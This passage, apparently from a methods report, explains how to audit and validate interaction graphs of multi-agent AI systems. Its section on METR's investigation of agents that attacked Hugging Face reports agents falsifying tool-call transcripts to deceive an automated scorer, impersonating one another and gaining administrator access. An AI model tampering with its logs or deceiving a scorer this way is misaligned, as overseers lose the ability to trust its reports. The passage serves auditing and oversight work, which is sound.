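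Narayanan and Nagaraj chose the penalties of 15 and 5 themselves and describe them as calibration choices. The ranking depends on these values. If the penalty for a blocked agent were 1 instead of 5, AG-10's total would fall to 32.4 and AG-05 would rank above it. The system sensibly does not use the penalties to decide which agents to block. It blocks every agent downstream of a failure, whatever its score.

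This rule amounts to a cascade in which every edge transmits the failure. In a simulated inventory of 17 agents, the failure of AG-01 blocked six others and left ten running. Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that the blocked set is exactly the set of downstream agents, but this follows from the rule and doesn't show that the six blocked agents had received bad data.

Blocking every agent downstream of a failure is cautious only if the graph has the right edges. In the six-agent system with both layers, this rule would respond to a failure at M by blocking all five other agents, which is safe but stops all work. With message edges alone, it would block only B, and R, W and C would keep reading M's notes.

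### Alternatives that agents can switch to

The same links can also carry one change easily and block another. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied populations of agents that had settled on a shared word. In each round, two random agents each chose a word and earned points if the words matched. A committed group of agents always chose a different word, and Flint and colleagues calculated how large this group had to be before the rest of the population switched.

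The answer depended strongly on the two words. With one DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3% could move the population from one word to another, but the reverse change needed more than 63%. For a different pair, the population switched in one direction without any committed agents, and no committed group of any size could reverse the change. Neither the links nor the rewards can explain the difference, because any agent could meet any other in all these cases and the rewards were the same for every word.

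Some changes took less total commitment in two stages, through an intermediate word, than directly, but this was true of fewer than 10% of the routes with a single intermediate. The presence of a third word could also make the direct change easier, even if nobody promoted that word. This happened in 15% to 40% of the combinations tested, depending on the model, though in other combinations the extra word made the change harder.

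Flint and colleagues obtained most of these thresholds from a mathematical model of very large populations, which they checked against simulations with language models. Each population used copies of a single model, and all the words were equally good. Deployed agents use different models, meet only some of the other agents and usually have reasons to prefer one option. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to real systems, but the thresholds differ enough between pairs to cast doubt on any single threshold for a whole graph.

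A firm therefore needs to measure resistance to a particular change. R, W and C might quickly follow O to a new report format yet refuse to drop a citation style, even though both requests would travel along the same three edges. A firm that tested only the format change would overestimate how easily the agents would give up the citation style. The firm should also repeat the test when it gives the agents a new option, since that option may change how readily they switch between the old ones.

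## Checking edges against the recorded interactions

The rankings and spread estimates so far rely on edges that have not been checked. In an edge audit, the analyst reads a random sample of the records behind the edges to estimate how many edges are false, then checks a random sample of unlinked pairs to estimate how many edges are missing. The graph's precision is the share of drawn edges that are real, and its recall is the share of real edges that the analyst drew.

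### Auditing the edges in the graph

Before anyone opens a record, the analyst writes down what would confirm an edge and what would count against it. For an error that R picked up from M, for example, the rule might require the wrong figure to appear in R's output. Setting the rule first stops the people reading the records from relaxing it when the evidence is thin.

Suppose a graph of 1,000 agents has 5,000 directed edges. The analyst picks 200 at random, and two people read the records behind each one without seeing each other's answers. Both confirm 140 edges and both reject 40. They disagree about 20, and each of them confirms ten of those. The readers agree on 90% of the edges, but two people who each confirmed 75% of the edges at random would already agree on 62.5%. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

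(0.90 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625) = 0.73

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The readers then discuss the 20 disputed edges and confirm ten. That brings the confirmed edges to 150 of 200, a precision of 0.75. The 95% interval is 0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/200), or about 0.69 to 0.81, and it covers only sampling error. Precision would have been 0.70 if the readers had confirmed none of the disputed edges and 0.80 if they had confirmed all of them, so the wording of the rule matters almost as much as the size of the sample. Reading more edges would narrow the interval but wouldn't settle what counts as confirmation.

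Some records may no longer exist. If the firm has deleted the logs behind 30 of the 50 unconfirmed edges, the status of those 30 is unknown, and the sample's precision is between 0.75 and 0.90.

A random sample also provides little information about any one agent. An agent with ten edges would have, on average, only 0.4 edges among the 200 sampled. If the firm plans to guard M because of its rank, somebody should read the records behind all of M's edges.

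### Auditing the pairs without an edge

The 1,000 agents form 999,000 ordered pairs, of which 994,000 have no edge. Suppose the readers check 1,000 of these at random and find two real links. At that rate, the graph is missing about 2,000 edges. About 3,750 of its 5,000 edges (75%) are real, so its recall is 3,750/(3,750 + 2,000), or about 0.65.

Two links are too few to estimate recall precisely. The 95% interval for the number of missing edges runs from about 240 to 7,200, so recall could be anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.94, even if the precision of 0.75 is exactly right. Checking 10,000 pairs and finding 20 links would still leave recall between about 0.55 and 0.76.

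The readers can find more missing edges by checking pairs that are likely to be linked. Suppose 20,000 of the unlinked pairs share a store, a group or a task. A random sample of 1,000 unlinked pairs would include only about 20 of them. The readers instead check 500 of these 20,000 pairs and 500 of the other 974,000. They find 45 links in the first 500 and none in the second. That rate implies about 1,800 missing edges among the pairs that share something. If all the confirmed edges also join such pairs, recall among these pairs is about 0.68, with an interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.74.

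The analyst has to scale up each group separately. Pooling the two samples would give 45 links in 1,000 pairs and an absurd estimate of nearly 45,000 missing edges. Even with no links found in 500 pairs, the rate in the second group could be as high as about 0.6%, or some 5,800 links among the other 974,000 pairs. Ruling these out by reading more would be slow. Agents that share no known store, group or task could affect each other only through a channel the firm doesn't know about, so searching for such channels is probably a better use of the time.

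Simple agreement between readers means little for unlinked pairs. If two readers each find two links, with no pair in common, they agree on 99.6% of the sample without agreeing on any link.

### An audit of the Hugging Face records

METR did a similar check when it investigated the agents that attacked Hugging Face. To find out how much of the agents' activity its transcripts contained, it picked random messages from a copy of the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one.

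OpenAI had assembled METR's early set of about 285 transcripts by searching for keywords connected with the intrusion. In a sample of 100 messages, METR found 15 about the attack and could trace only three of them to a transcript in that set. OpenAI searched for the same 15 more thoroughly and traced six. It then searched for about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. This search missed some matches, and OpenAI's analysis estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. Reading the 285 transcripts more closely would not have revealed the gap, because nothing in them showed what was missing. The increase from three to six also shows that measured recall depends on how thorough the search is.

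OpenAI later added 1,196 transcripts by selecting every run from the relevant dates that mentioned the board's location. METR already had some of these. It repeated the test on the enlarged set and traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action. It matched six more to an agent but not to an action, usually because the transcript ended too early or the agent's container had reset and wiped part of the record. It could not identify the author of the remaining message. METR concludes that the agents in its set wrote well over 95% of the board's messages. The sample is slightly too small to support that wording, since the confidence interval for 99 successes in 100 starts just below 95%.

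Edge rules based on text patterns also need an audit. METR counted 24,778 messages aimed at particular agents by searching for certain prefixes together with "to" or "from", and it suspects that this strict rule missed many others. It used a looser rule to find the 351 messages attributed to scripts that outlasted their agents' runs, and it expects most of those to be false matches. Edges drawn from the strict rule would therefore have low recall, and edges drawn from the looser rule would have low precision.

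### Where collection limits remove edges

Readers can't confirm a link that left no record, and researchers couldn't collect many of the comments on Moltbook. Price and colleagues could collect at most 100 comments per post and no replies to comments. When they requested later pages of a long discussion, the site's interface tended to return the same top comments. They also got no comments for 1,006 posts that were listed as having some, because the post had been deleted or the request had failed. Holtz could collect up to 1,000 comments per post, a limit that affected only a few posts.

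A collection can omit most of a day's comments. For 5 February, Price and colleagues have 22,972 comments, while Ayan reports 4.4 million, so their graph contains about 0.5% of the comments he found. Some of the difference is probably automated flooding, since the four accounts that Li suspected of having a single operator were busiest that day. Omitting those comments may matter little in a study of conversation, but it would remove the main subject of a study of who can flood the platform.

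Where comments are missing matters more than how many there are. Suppose author A writes one post and 2,000 agents comment on it. Author B writes ten posts, and each gets comments from 80 agents who comment on nothing else.

| | A's commenters | B's commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Complete data | 2,000 | 800 |
| Half of all comments lost at random | About 1,000 | About 400 |
| Limit of 1,000 per post | 1,000 | 800 |
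| Limit of 100 per post | 100 | 800 |

Random loss shrinks both numbers but keeps A first, while the limit of 100 puts B far ahead. In the graph drawn by Price and colleagues, an author can have more than 100 commenters only by writing more than one post, and eudaemon_0 needed at least five posts to reach 423. In-degree in that graph therefore partly measures how often an agent posts.

In *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of limited data*, Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt (2006) are more optimistic about rankings from incomplete data. They generated random networks, added or deleted nodes and edges at random, and compared the centrality scores before and after. Accuracy fell smoothly and predictably as the error grew, and the different centrality measures responded in much the same way. They concluded that, for random networks with random errors, it should be possible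 to put confidence intervals around centrality scores.

Neither condition holds on Moltbook. A few accounts have far more edges than the rest, and the limit removes comments only from posts with more than 100. The chance of losing an edge therefore depends on the popularity that the ranking is supposed to measure. If the interface chooses its top comments by votes, the limit also favours commenters who are already popular. An interval that assumes edges are lost at random would be too narrow and centred on the wrong value.

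Price and colleagues recognise that the limit affects the most central accounts most, and advise readers to treat their figures as lower bounds. That is right for in-degree, because restoring a missing comment can never reduce it, but not for PageRank. PageRank scores always add up to 1, so if restored comments raise one author's score, they must lower the score of at least one other author.

They also call their daily reciprocity figures lower bounds because the limit may remove especially many mutual edges. It could just as well remove mostly one-way edges, which would raise the figure. Suppose 20 of 100 edges belong to mutual pairs, so reciprocity is 20%. If the limit removes 40 one-way edges from passing commenters on a popular post, measured reciprocity rises to 33%. The comparison of the Moltbook comment graphs suggested that missing whole posts tends to lower the figure, so the direction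 of the total error is unclear.

An analyst can test how much a limit matters by imposing it on more complete data. For example, the analyst could keep only 100 comments per post from Holtz's collection, recalculate the ranking and count how many of the top 20 agents stay in the top 20. If most do, the limit is less of a concern for that ranking.

### Estimating edges from repeated records

When a firm has several records of the same agents, it can use them to estimate how reliable each edge is. Newman (2018) sets out a method for this in *Network structure from rich but noisy data*. In its simplest version, the analyst checks every pair *N* times and counts the number of times, *E*, that a link appears. The method has three unknown rates:

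- α, the chance that a check records a link that exists
- β, the chance that a check records a link that doesn't exist
- ρ, the share of all pairs that are really linked

The probability that a given pair is linked is then

*Q* = ρα^*E*(1 − α)^(*N* − *E*) / [ρα^*E*(1 − α)^(*N* − *E*) + (1 − ρ)β^*E*(1 − β)^(*N* − *E*)]

Suppose we run five checks, with α at 0.6, β at 0.002 and ρ at 0.006. A pair that appears linked in only one of the five has about a 4% chance of being linked, because real links are so rare that most single sightings are errors. If the pair appears linked in two checks, the chance is 97%. At these rates, two sightings would be a sensible cut-off.

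In practice nobody knows the three rates beforehand, so the analyst starts by guessing them. The analyst then calculates *Q* for every pair and uses those probabilities to estimate the rates better. For example, the new α is the average share of checks in which a link appeared, with each pair weighted by its *Q*. The analyst repeats these two calculations until the results stop changing. This doesn't require a set of links already known to be real, though an edge audit is a good way to check the result.

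The method can also help the analyst check how reliable a ranking is. The analyst can generate 1,000 graphs in which each edge appears with its own probability, then rank the agents in each one. If M comes first in 950 of them, its top rank is fairly reliable. If it comes first in only 400, the firm should probably protect the runner-up as well.

However, this version assumes that errors are independent and that all pairs have the same error rates. The limit on Moltbook comments breaks both assumptions, because each new collection would lose comments from the same popular posts. The method would also treat five copies of one faulty log as five confirmations. Where possible, the checks should come from different sources, such as the sender's log, the recipient's log and the network's own traffic records. The method can't separate false links from real ones using a single collection.

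Daily records also make α harder to interpret. If O sends R work only on Mondays, the absence of a message on Tuesday isn't an error. The analyst would have to interpret α as the chance that a linked pair both communicates and leaves a record on a given day, and that chance probably differs between pairs.

### Does the edge record an interaction?

An accurately recorded comment can still be poor evidence that two agents interacted. Holtz identified the 34.1% of Moltbook messages that were exact duplicates by converting each message's full text into a short code, called a hash, and looking for matches. He attributes 16.1% of all messages to seven templates, but the counts he lists for them add up to 9,639, only about 7.5% of his posts and comments. The 34.1% doesn't depend on that list, but somebody should recalculate the 16.1% before relying on it.

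Whether duplicate posts are evidence of an edge depends on who posted them. Copies from a single account suggest a script that posts without reading anything. If 500 accounts post the same text, they may share an operator or a template, or some may have copied it from others. Copying would be good evidence of influence, so an analyst who deleted every duplicate as spam would lose the best trace of a spreading instruction. The order of the copies and each account's earlier activity can help distinguish these cases.

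In Holtz's data, 93.5% of comments received no reply, but that doesn't make them false edges. A comment that responds to something specific in the post is good evidence that the commenter read it, so even without a reply it can confirm an edge that represents attention, though not one that represents conversation.

Ayan compared comments with the posts above them and found that they were more similar in meaning than random pairings. At least some commenters must therefore have responded to the post or its general subject. This result is an average, so it doesn't show which edges are real. To check an individual edge, a reader could look at the comment alongside five posts from the same submolt and try to pick the one it answered. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. A comment such as "this hits different" would usually fail even if the commenter had read the post carefully, so failure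 means only that the text doesn't prove the commenter read it.

Ayan argues that the shallow threads and low reciprocity that Holtz reported come largely from mixing ordinary discussion with token transactions. That seems doubtful for Holtz's data, which end on 31 January. In those data, 94.6% of posts had at least one comment, whereas Ayan found that only 8.2% of transactional posts did. If that rate already applied in January, at most about 6% of Holtz's posts were transactions. Most of those would have had no comments, and removing a post without comments doesn't change a reply graph. Ayan's argument is more plausible for the later weeks, when transactional posts were far more common and some of them drew many comments.

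### Are the records true?

Even a complete log can be false if the agents have altered it. METR found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. A tool call is an action such as running a command, and it was falsified if the transcript showed a different command or output from the real one. The share of individual tool calls that were falsified must be far smaller than 7%, since most transcripts were very long and all the falsification METR found was small in scale and easy to spot.

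The true share of transcripts with tampering is probably somewhat higher, because METR searched for it with an AI model and the search missed several cases, including one by the agent that had set up the message board. METR looked for subtler falsification and found none, but acknowledges that the most successful falsification would be the hardest to detect.

The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer. They wrongly believed it would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks in the permitted way. On 9 July they could add false text before a command's real output. By 11 July they could suppress the real output, and then make the transcript show one command while a different one ran.

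The last method is the most serious for a graph, because a transcript could show a harmless command in place of a message to another agent. But according to METR, the agents could not see any output that was missing from their own transcripts, so an agent could hide what it sent more easily than what it read. If A's transcript omits a message to B, the text should still appear in B's transcript when B reads it, so the analyst should check both agents' transcripts for an edge between them.

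Records outside the agent's control are better still. The copy of the message board listed messages independently of the transcripts, so a message with no matching action in the transcripts would point to missing or altered activity. The state of a disk can also contradict a transcript. One agent tested a falsification method with a command that should have created a file, and the transcript showed a false output, but no file existed. Request logs kept by the package repository or by the outside servers that the agents contacted could also expose a hidden upload.

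These records help only if the agents can't change them. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted the board, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed, and thinks it unlikely that they altered the board much. A firm can avoid this doubt by sending its logs, as it creates them, to storage that no agent can write to.

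Sender names need checking as well. Any agent could post on the board under any name, and on 13 July one admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 had published keys and signed 429 messages, less than 1% of the non-file messages on the board. A valid signature shows that a message came from the holder of a particular key, but not which agent holds it. METR traced messages back to transcripts and found that a name usually belonged to one agent.

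Errors in timing can reverse an edge. METR's transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. To test the estimates, it hid about 139,000 known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. The test favoured stretches with many known times, so typical errors elsewhere are probably larger. If the estimates put B's read 30 seconds after A's write, the true order is uncertain and the analyst should look for other evidence, such as B quoting the message.

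### AI models as readers

Two people can read the records behind 200 edges, but not a thousand transcripts that often run to millions of tokens each. METR left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which used roughly $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI in six days. METR says the investigation would have been infeasible in that time without the agents, but that they were often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When the model searched for agents that had considered alerting humans, it returned ten cases, but only three to six were real.

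Small changes in the instructions for a search can change the result considerably. METR's final search found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which also counted some other attempts to deceive the scorer, put the figure at about 50%.

A model that reads the transcripts may also share the faults of the agents in them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR noticed that when it read transcripts, it often adopted the agent's point of view. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of the model suggested that the summary might have overstated the problem. METR found no case of the model lying, but doubts it would have noticed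 one. Agreement between two copies of one model is therefore poor evidence that an edge is real, and at least one reader should be a person or a different model.

A firm can have an AI model check every edge, then have people check a sample to correct the model's results. Suppose the model reads the records behind all 5,000 edges and confirms 4,200, which would give a precision of 0.84. People then read the records behind 200 randomly chosen edges to correct that estimate.

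| Model's answer | Edges in the human sample | Confirmed by people | Edges in the whole graph | Estimated real edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 168 | 142 | 4,200 | 3,550 |
| Not confirmed | 32 | 8 | 800 | 200 |

The corrected total is 3,750 real edges, which gives a precision of 0.75. People must read some of the edges that the model rejected, because a quarter of its rejections were wrong. They should also judge each edge before they see the model's answer, since its mistakes may otherwise influence their judgment.

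### Reading logs without exposing everything

The records behind an edge may contain private material. The six-agent system's mail agent, M, handles messages from people outside the firm who never agreed to an audit. Reading a random sample of 200 records instead of all of them limits the exposure. The firm can limit it further by starting with data that contain no message text. An access log can show that R never opened a note, which is enough to reject an edge without reading the note. Hashes like Holtz's can show that two agents sent identical text, but they stop matching if one agent changes a single character.

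Some questions require the full text, such as whether R used a wrong figure from M's note. For those edges, the firm can remove names before the readers start, or let outside readers work on its premises and take away only their conclusions. METR worked largely in the second way at OpenAI. It read unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI, to protect its intellectual property, let METR publish only thirty raw excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and METR had to paraphrase others. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. Outsiders can't repeat the reading, so they have to trust METR's account of the records.

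## Testing whether the graph predicts what happens

Every edge in a graph can pass an audit while the graph remains useless for judging risk. The edge from M to R may be correct because R opens all of M's notes, yet R may ignore nearly everything in them. An analyst can test a graph in four ways, each of which gives stronger evidence than the last but takes more work:

1. Comparing the graph with random graphs shows whether a pattern needs any explanation beyond how active each agent is.
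2. Redrawing it under other edge rules shows which conclusions depend on the analyst's choices.
3. Predicting incidents that played no part in building the graph shows whether it is useful.
4. Changing something in a test copy of the system can show whether one agent's output really causes another's behaviour.

### Comparing with shuffled graphs

A few very busy agents can produce striking patterns by themselves. To account for this, the analyst randomly shuffles who comments on whom while keeping each agent's in-degree and out-degree the same. Each step takes two edges, such as A to B and C to D, and swaps their ends to give A to D and C to B. After many thousands of swaps, the analyst calculates the same statistic for the shuffled graph, then repeats the process many times to get a range of values. If the real value is far outside that range, the agents' activity and popularity can't fully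 explain it.

Hou and Ji also compared features other than three-agent patterns in their Moltbook comment graph with those in shuffled versions. Clustering and modularity were well above the shuffled values, and busy agents were linked to quiet ones even more often than their degrees alone would produce. Communities were more equal in size than in the shuffled graphs. But the share of agents in the largest connected group was about the same as in the shuffled graphs, so the 99.9% that Sodano and colleagues found in their largest group may reflect little more than how active the accounts were.

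The high clustering is hard to reconcile with the finding that connected patterns of three agents, even closed triangles, were rarer than expected by chance. Shuffling changes the number of connected trios only modestly, so clustering far above chance should mean more triangles than expected by chance. However, the clustering figure covers the whole graph, while the triangle counts come from the sample of 5,000 agents, which would leave out about 70% of the most connected ones. Someone should count the triangles in the whole graph before anyone relies on either result.

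Even a pattern well above chance may have nothing to do with risk. A script that comments on every new post in one submolt would raise clustering even if it read none of them. The shuffle also ignores dates and topics, so it can link an agent that left in January to one that arrived in February. Swapping edges only within the same day and submolt would be a stricter test.

### Changing the edge rule

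De Choudhury, Mason and colleagues (2010), in *Inferring Relevant Social Networks from Interpersonal Communication*, showed how much one threshold can change a graph. They used two years of email among 19,817 people at an American university, and emails from the energy company Enron. They gave each pair of people a weight of √(*ab*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of emails each sent the other per year, and drew an edge if the weight was above the threshold. Nine emails one way and four the other give a weight of six, but if only one person writes, the weight is zero.

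Earlier researchers had used definitions close to three of these thresholds. On the university data, they give very different graphs:

| Threshold | Average contacts per person | Average number of people within two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39.3 | 1,845 |
| 5 | 25.3 | 956 |
| 15 | 2.7 | 16 |

An analyst could calculate from the same emails that a rumour can reach either 1,845 people or 16 in two steps.

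De Choudhury and colleagues proposed choosing the threshold by how well the graph predicts a known outcome. They used each person's contacts to predict gender, position at the university and future emailing, and compared communities in the graph with the university's schools. Accuracy peaked at thresholds between 5 and 10, where it was up to 30% better than when they kept every edge. The best thresholds were in a similar range for the Enron data.

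That range shouldn't be applied to agents. De Choudhury and colleagues suggest that their tasks may all reflect similar people's tendency to communicate, and they acknowledge that their graphs leave out direction, timing and type of tie. In the six-agent system, their formula would delete the edge from M to B at any threshold because B never replies.

The method is still useful if the analyst has a record of the harm being studied. For planted instructions, the best rule for drawing edges is the one that best predicts which agents obeyed them. The analyst should choose the rule using some of the incidents and measure its accuracy on the rest, because the rule that scores best out of twenty will do so partly by luck.

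Without such a record, the analyst can still report which conclusions hold under every reasonable rule. For Moltbook comments, the choices might include two possible receivers for a reply, three cut-offs, keeping or dropping duplicate comments, and merging or separating accounts that may share an operator. These give 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 graphs. If an agent is in the top ten in all 24, its place there doesn't depend on these choices. If it is in the top ten in only 13, the analyst should find out which choices remove it. Agreement among the 24 graphs is weaker evidence than it looks, since they all come from the same records and leave out silent readers.

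The rules also have to suit the same harm. If a firm is worried that O will stop working, M ranking first in the store graph is no reason to doubt O's importance.

### Predicting later incidents

A firm could build a graph from its records for January to June, then use it to predict which agents were affected by incidents from July to September. Those incidents must not contribute any edges, or the graph would already contain the answers. The firm also needs a simple baseline, and message volume is a good one because busy agents turn up in more incidents of every kind.

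Suppose the firm has 100 agents and later has 20 incidents, each starting at a known agent and reaching five others. For every incident, each method lists the ten agents it rates most likely to be reached.

| Method | Affected agents listed, out of 100 | Incidents where it beat volume | Incidents where it did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | About 10 | | |
| Message volume | 34 | | |
| Message graph | 38 | 7 | 5 |
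| Store graph | 61 | 14 | 3 |

The message graph is hardly better at finding affected agents than a list of the busiest agents (the volume row). It finds nearly four times as many as random choice, so leaving out the volume row would make the graph look more impressive than it is. The store graph does better than volume in 14 of the 17 incidents where the two differ. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur only about 1% of the time.

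Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, give an example of why the baseline matters. In data from an agent-safety benchmark, the malicious content was in a service response in 84.9% of the runs with successful attacks, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks used that channel. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show that either channel was more dangerous.

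### Structure and content together

A graph may predict better when combined with the text of the messages. Luo, Fan and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic-Geometric Co-Evolution* (2026), using about 2,000 normal runs and 2,000 risk runs of simulated teams of 12 to 15 agents.

Their measure of structure is the curvature of each edge:

κ = 1 − *W*/*d*

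Here *d* is the distance between the two agents, and *W* is the smallest average distance needed to move one agent's neighbourhood onto the other's. Curvature is positive if the neighbourhoods largely overlap, as in an echo chamber, and negative if the edge is a narrow bridge between groups. The system learns from normal runs how message meanings and curvature usually change together, then raises an alarm when they depart from its predictions.

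Each number below is the chance that a randomly chosen risk run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen normal run. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Attacks | Failures without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Content only | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Curvature only | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Neural network using the graph and agent features | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Content and curvature together | 0.88 | 0.83 |

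Curvature alone also raised false alarms in 32% of healthy periods with unusually high curvature, such as periods of intense collaboration, compared with 7% for the combined method, so an analyst looking only at the graph could easily mistake brainstorming for collusion.

The curvature-only method already uses content, because Luo and colleagues weight each edge by how fluent a message is and how similar it is to the other agent's previous message. The comparison therefore separates structure from content less cleanly than the table suggests. They also write that removing the link between the two signals hurt performance most, but their figures show a bigger drop from removing curvature (0.88 to 0.75) than from removing the link (0.88 to 0.81).

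On average, the combined method first warned of an attack 10.2 rounds before the first openly harmful message, compared with 5.8 rounds for content alone. For failures without an attack, the study reports a lead of 3.4 rounds but also states that no harmful messages appeared, so it is unclear what that lead was measured against. All the data are synthetic, and the study doesn't compare its method with message volume.

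### Which agent caused the failure?

Testing the graph against past incidents requires knowing where each one began. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 labelled failures from 127 systems of language-model agents. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would turn the failure into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted.

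Three experts applied this definition by reading the logs, not by correcting a step and rerunning the system. They spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels before discussing them. At best, the automated methods that Zhang and colleagues tested identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. No method found the right step more than 8.8% of the time on Magentic-One, the one hand-built system in the set.

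Models have become much better at identifying which agent and which step caused a failure. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 66.7% of failures from automatically generated systems and the right step in 50.8%. On the hand-built system, it scored 82.1% for the agent and 35.7% for the step. The older Opus 4.8 did better at finding the step on the hand-built system (39.3%), but the percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 failures, so that lead amounts to one failure.

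Small models may also hold more information about the failing step than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and it identified the failing step in 47.6% of failures from the generated systems. The best prompt for the same model identified it in 14.3%. However, the classifier learned from labelled failures in the same benchmark, which gave it an advantage over the prompts.

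*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) tested directly whether a graph helps. The method uses a model to identify which earlier steps each step depended on, draws those dependencies as edges, and then checks whether the receiving agent used its source correctly. In one example, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent read the result as Honolulu and Quincy. Although the edge between the two steps is correct, following it back would lead an analyst to blame the program instead of the agent that misread its result.

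The table shows how often the model found the decisive step when given different evidence. The last two columns come from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark.

| Evidence given to the model | Hand-built system | Generated systems | Pro: Magentic-One | Pro: DyLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 24.1% | 50.0% | 78.7% | 52.6% |
| Log and dependency edges | 27.6% | 51.6% | 78.4% | 53.9% |
| Log, edges and checks of use | 31.0% | 54.0% | 80.9% | 56.6% |
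| Same evidence, shuffled between pairs of steps | 25.9% | 52.4% | 76.7% | 52.0% |

Edges alone raised accuracy slightly in three cases and lowered it slightly in the fourth. On the generated systems, shuffled evidence did slightly better than real edges alone. Adding the checks raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points in all four cases, so how an agent used its source seems to matter more than the connection itself. These gains are modest, and on the hand-built system the checks added only two correct answers out of 58.

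Who&When Pro has more certain labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators inserted one error into each successful run and kept the run only if it then failed, which produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. But inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. With the full evidence, Guo and colleagues found the decisive step in 80.9% of the Pro failures from Magentic-One, compared with 31.0% of that system's natural failures. Natural failures often contain several mistakes and have less certain labels, so the gap doesn't only reflect how hard the errors are to find.

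In 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs in Pro, a progress log also revealed the inserted step until Guo and colleagues removed it. A method tested on the unedited logs could therefore score well without diagnosing anything. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that failures from single agents are now nearly solved on this benchmark, so it uses only the 1,750 text-only runs with several agents.

Because step labels are this uncertain, a firm testing its graph against natural failures should rely more on agent labels and repeat the test without the disputed cases. If removing those cases changes which graph predicts better, the labels are too weak for the firm to use them to choose between the graphs.

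### Following a marker through a test copy

A log can show that R repeated M's claim, but R might have made the same claim without M. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that establishing M's influence requires an intervention. The analyst restores a copy of the system from the middle of a run, changes only what R sees, lets the copy continue and compares the results.

The copy has to behave like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored snapshots from 24 points in a test environment where tools sometimes failed at random. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when 5% of tool calls failed and at 20 points when 20% did. The snapshots had left out the position of the random-number generator. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored it, all the copies matched the original. They used a fixed program instead of a language model, and the differences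 never changed the final score, so the effect on real agents is unknown. Comparing an unchanged copy with the original is still an easy check, and it revealed a fault that comparing copies only with each other would have missed.

A simpler intervention is to insert and track a harmless marker, such as an invented order code that no agent would write by chance. In a test copy of the six-agent system, with fake payments and no outside email, the firm puts the code into M's notes and its jobs for B, then counts how often each agent repeats the code. The predictions below come from the cascade model with a transmission probability of 0.5, and the results are invented.

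| Agent | Predicted from messages | Predicted from messages and store | Share of 40 runs in which the agent repeated the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| R | 0 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| W | 0 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| C | 0 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| O | 0 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Average number reached | 0.50 | 3.16 | 2.70 |

The average error per agent is 0.44 for the message graph and 0.11 for the combined graph. Changing the transmission probability could not fix the message graph's predictions, because M's messages reach only B. The combined graph's largest error is at C, which repeated the code in 12 runs when the model predicted about 24. C's edges may all be real, but as a checker it passes on less than the others, so the firm should lower the probability on the edges into C and test the new prediction on new runs.

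Removing a channel tests whether the graph is complete. If the firm closes the store, only B should receive the code. If R still repeats it, the two agents are connected in a way the graph leaves out.

Removing an agent is harder to interpret. The combined graph predicts that without O, the code would reach 2.25 of the other four agents on average, down from 2.58. But removing O also leaves R with no tasks, so R may never open the store. The firm can instead replace O with a simple program that assigns the same tasks and deletes the code from every message. This separates the effect of O passing on the code from the effect of O assigning tasks. The predicted difference is small, so 40 runs of each version might not be enough to detect it.

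The firm should judge an intervention by an outcome that doesn't come from the graph. When Yang and colleagues turned on repairs in one test with four agents, the number of faults their Dynamic Interaction Graph flagged rose from 2.6 to 9.1 per run. But the error in the final answer fell from 0.69 to 0.59, because the repairs kept the agents working on problems they would otherwise have abandoned. A firm that counted only flagged faults would have concluded that the repairs made things worse.

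### Are serious cascades too rare to test?

A firm that has never had a serious cascade may object that it has nothing to predict, and this does limit what it can claim. If 300 test runs produce no cascade, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a firm that runs 10,000 tasks a month would have 100 cascades a month.

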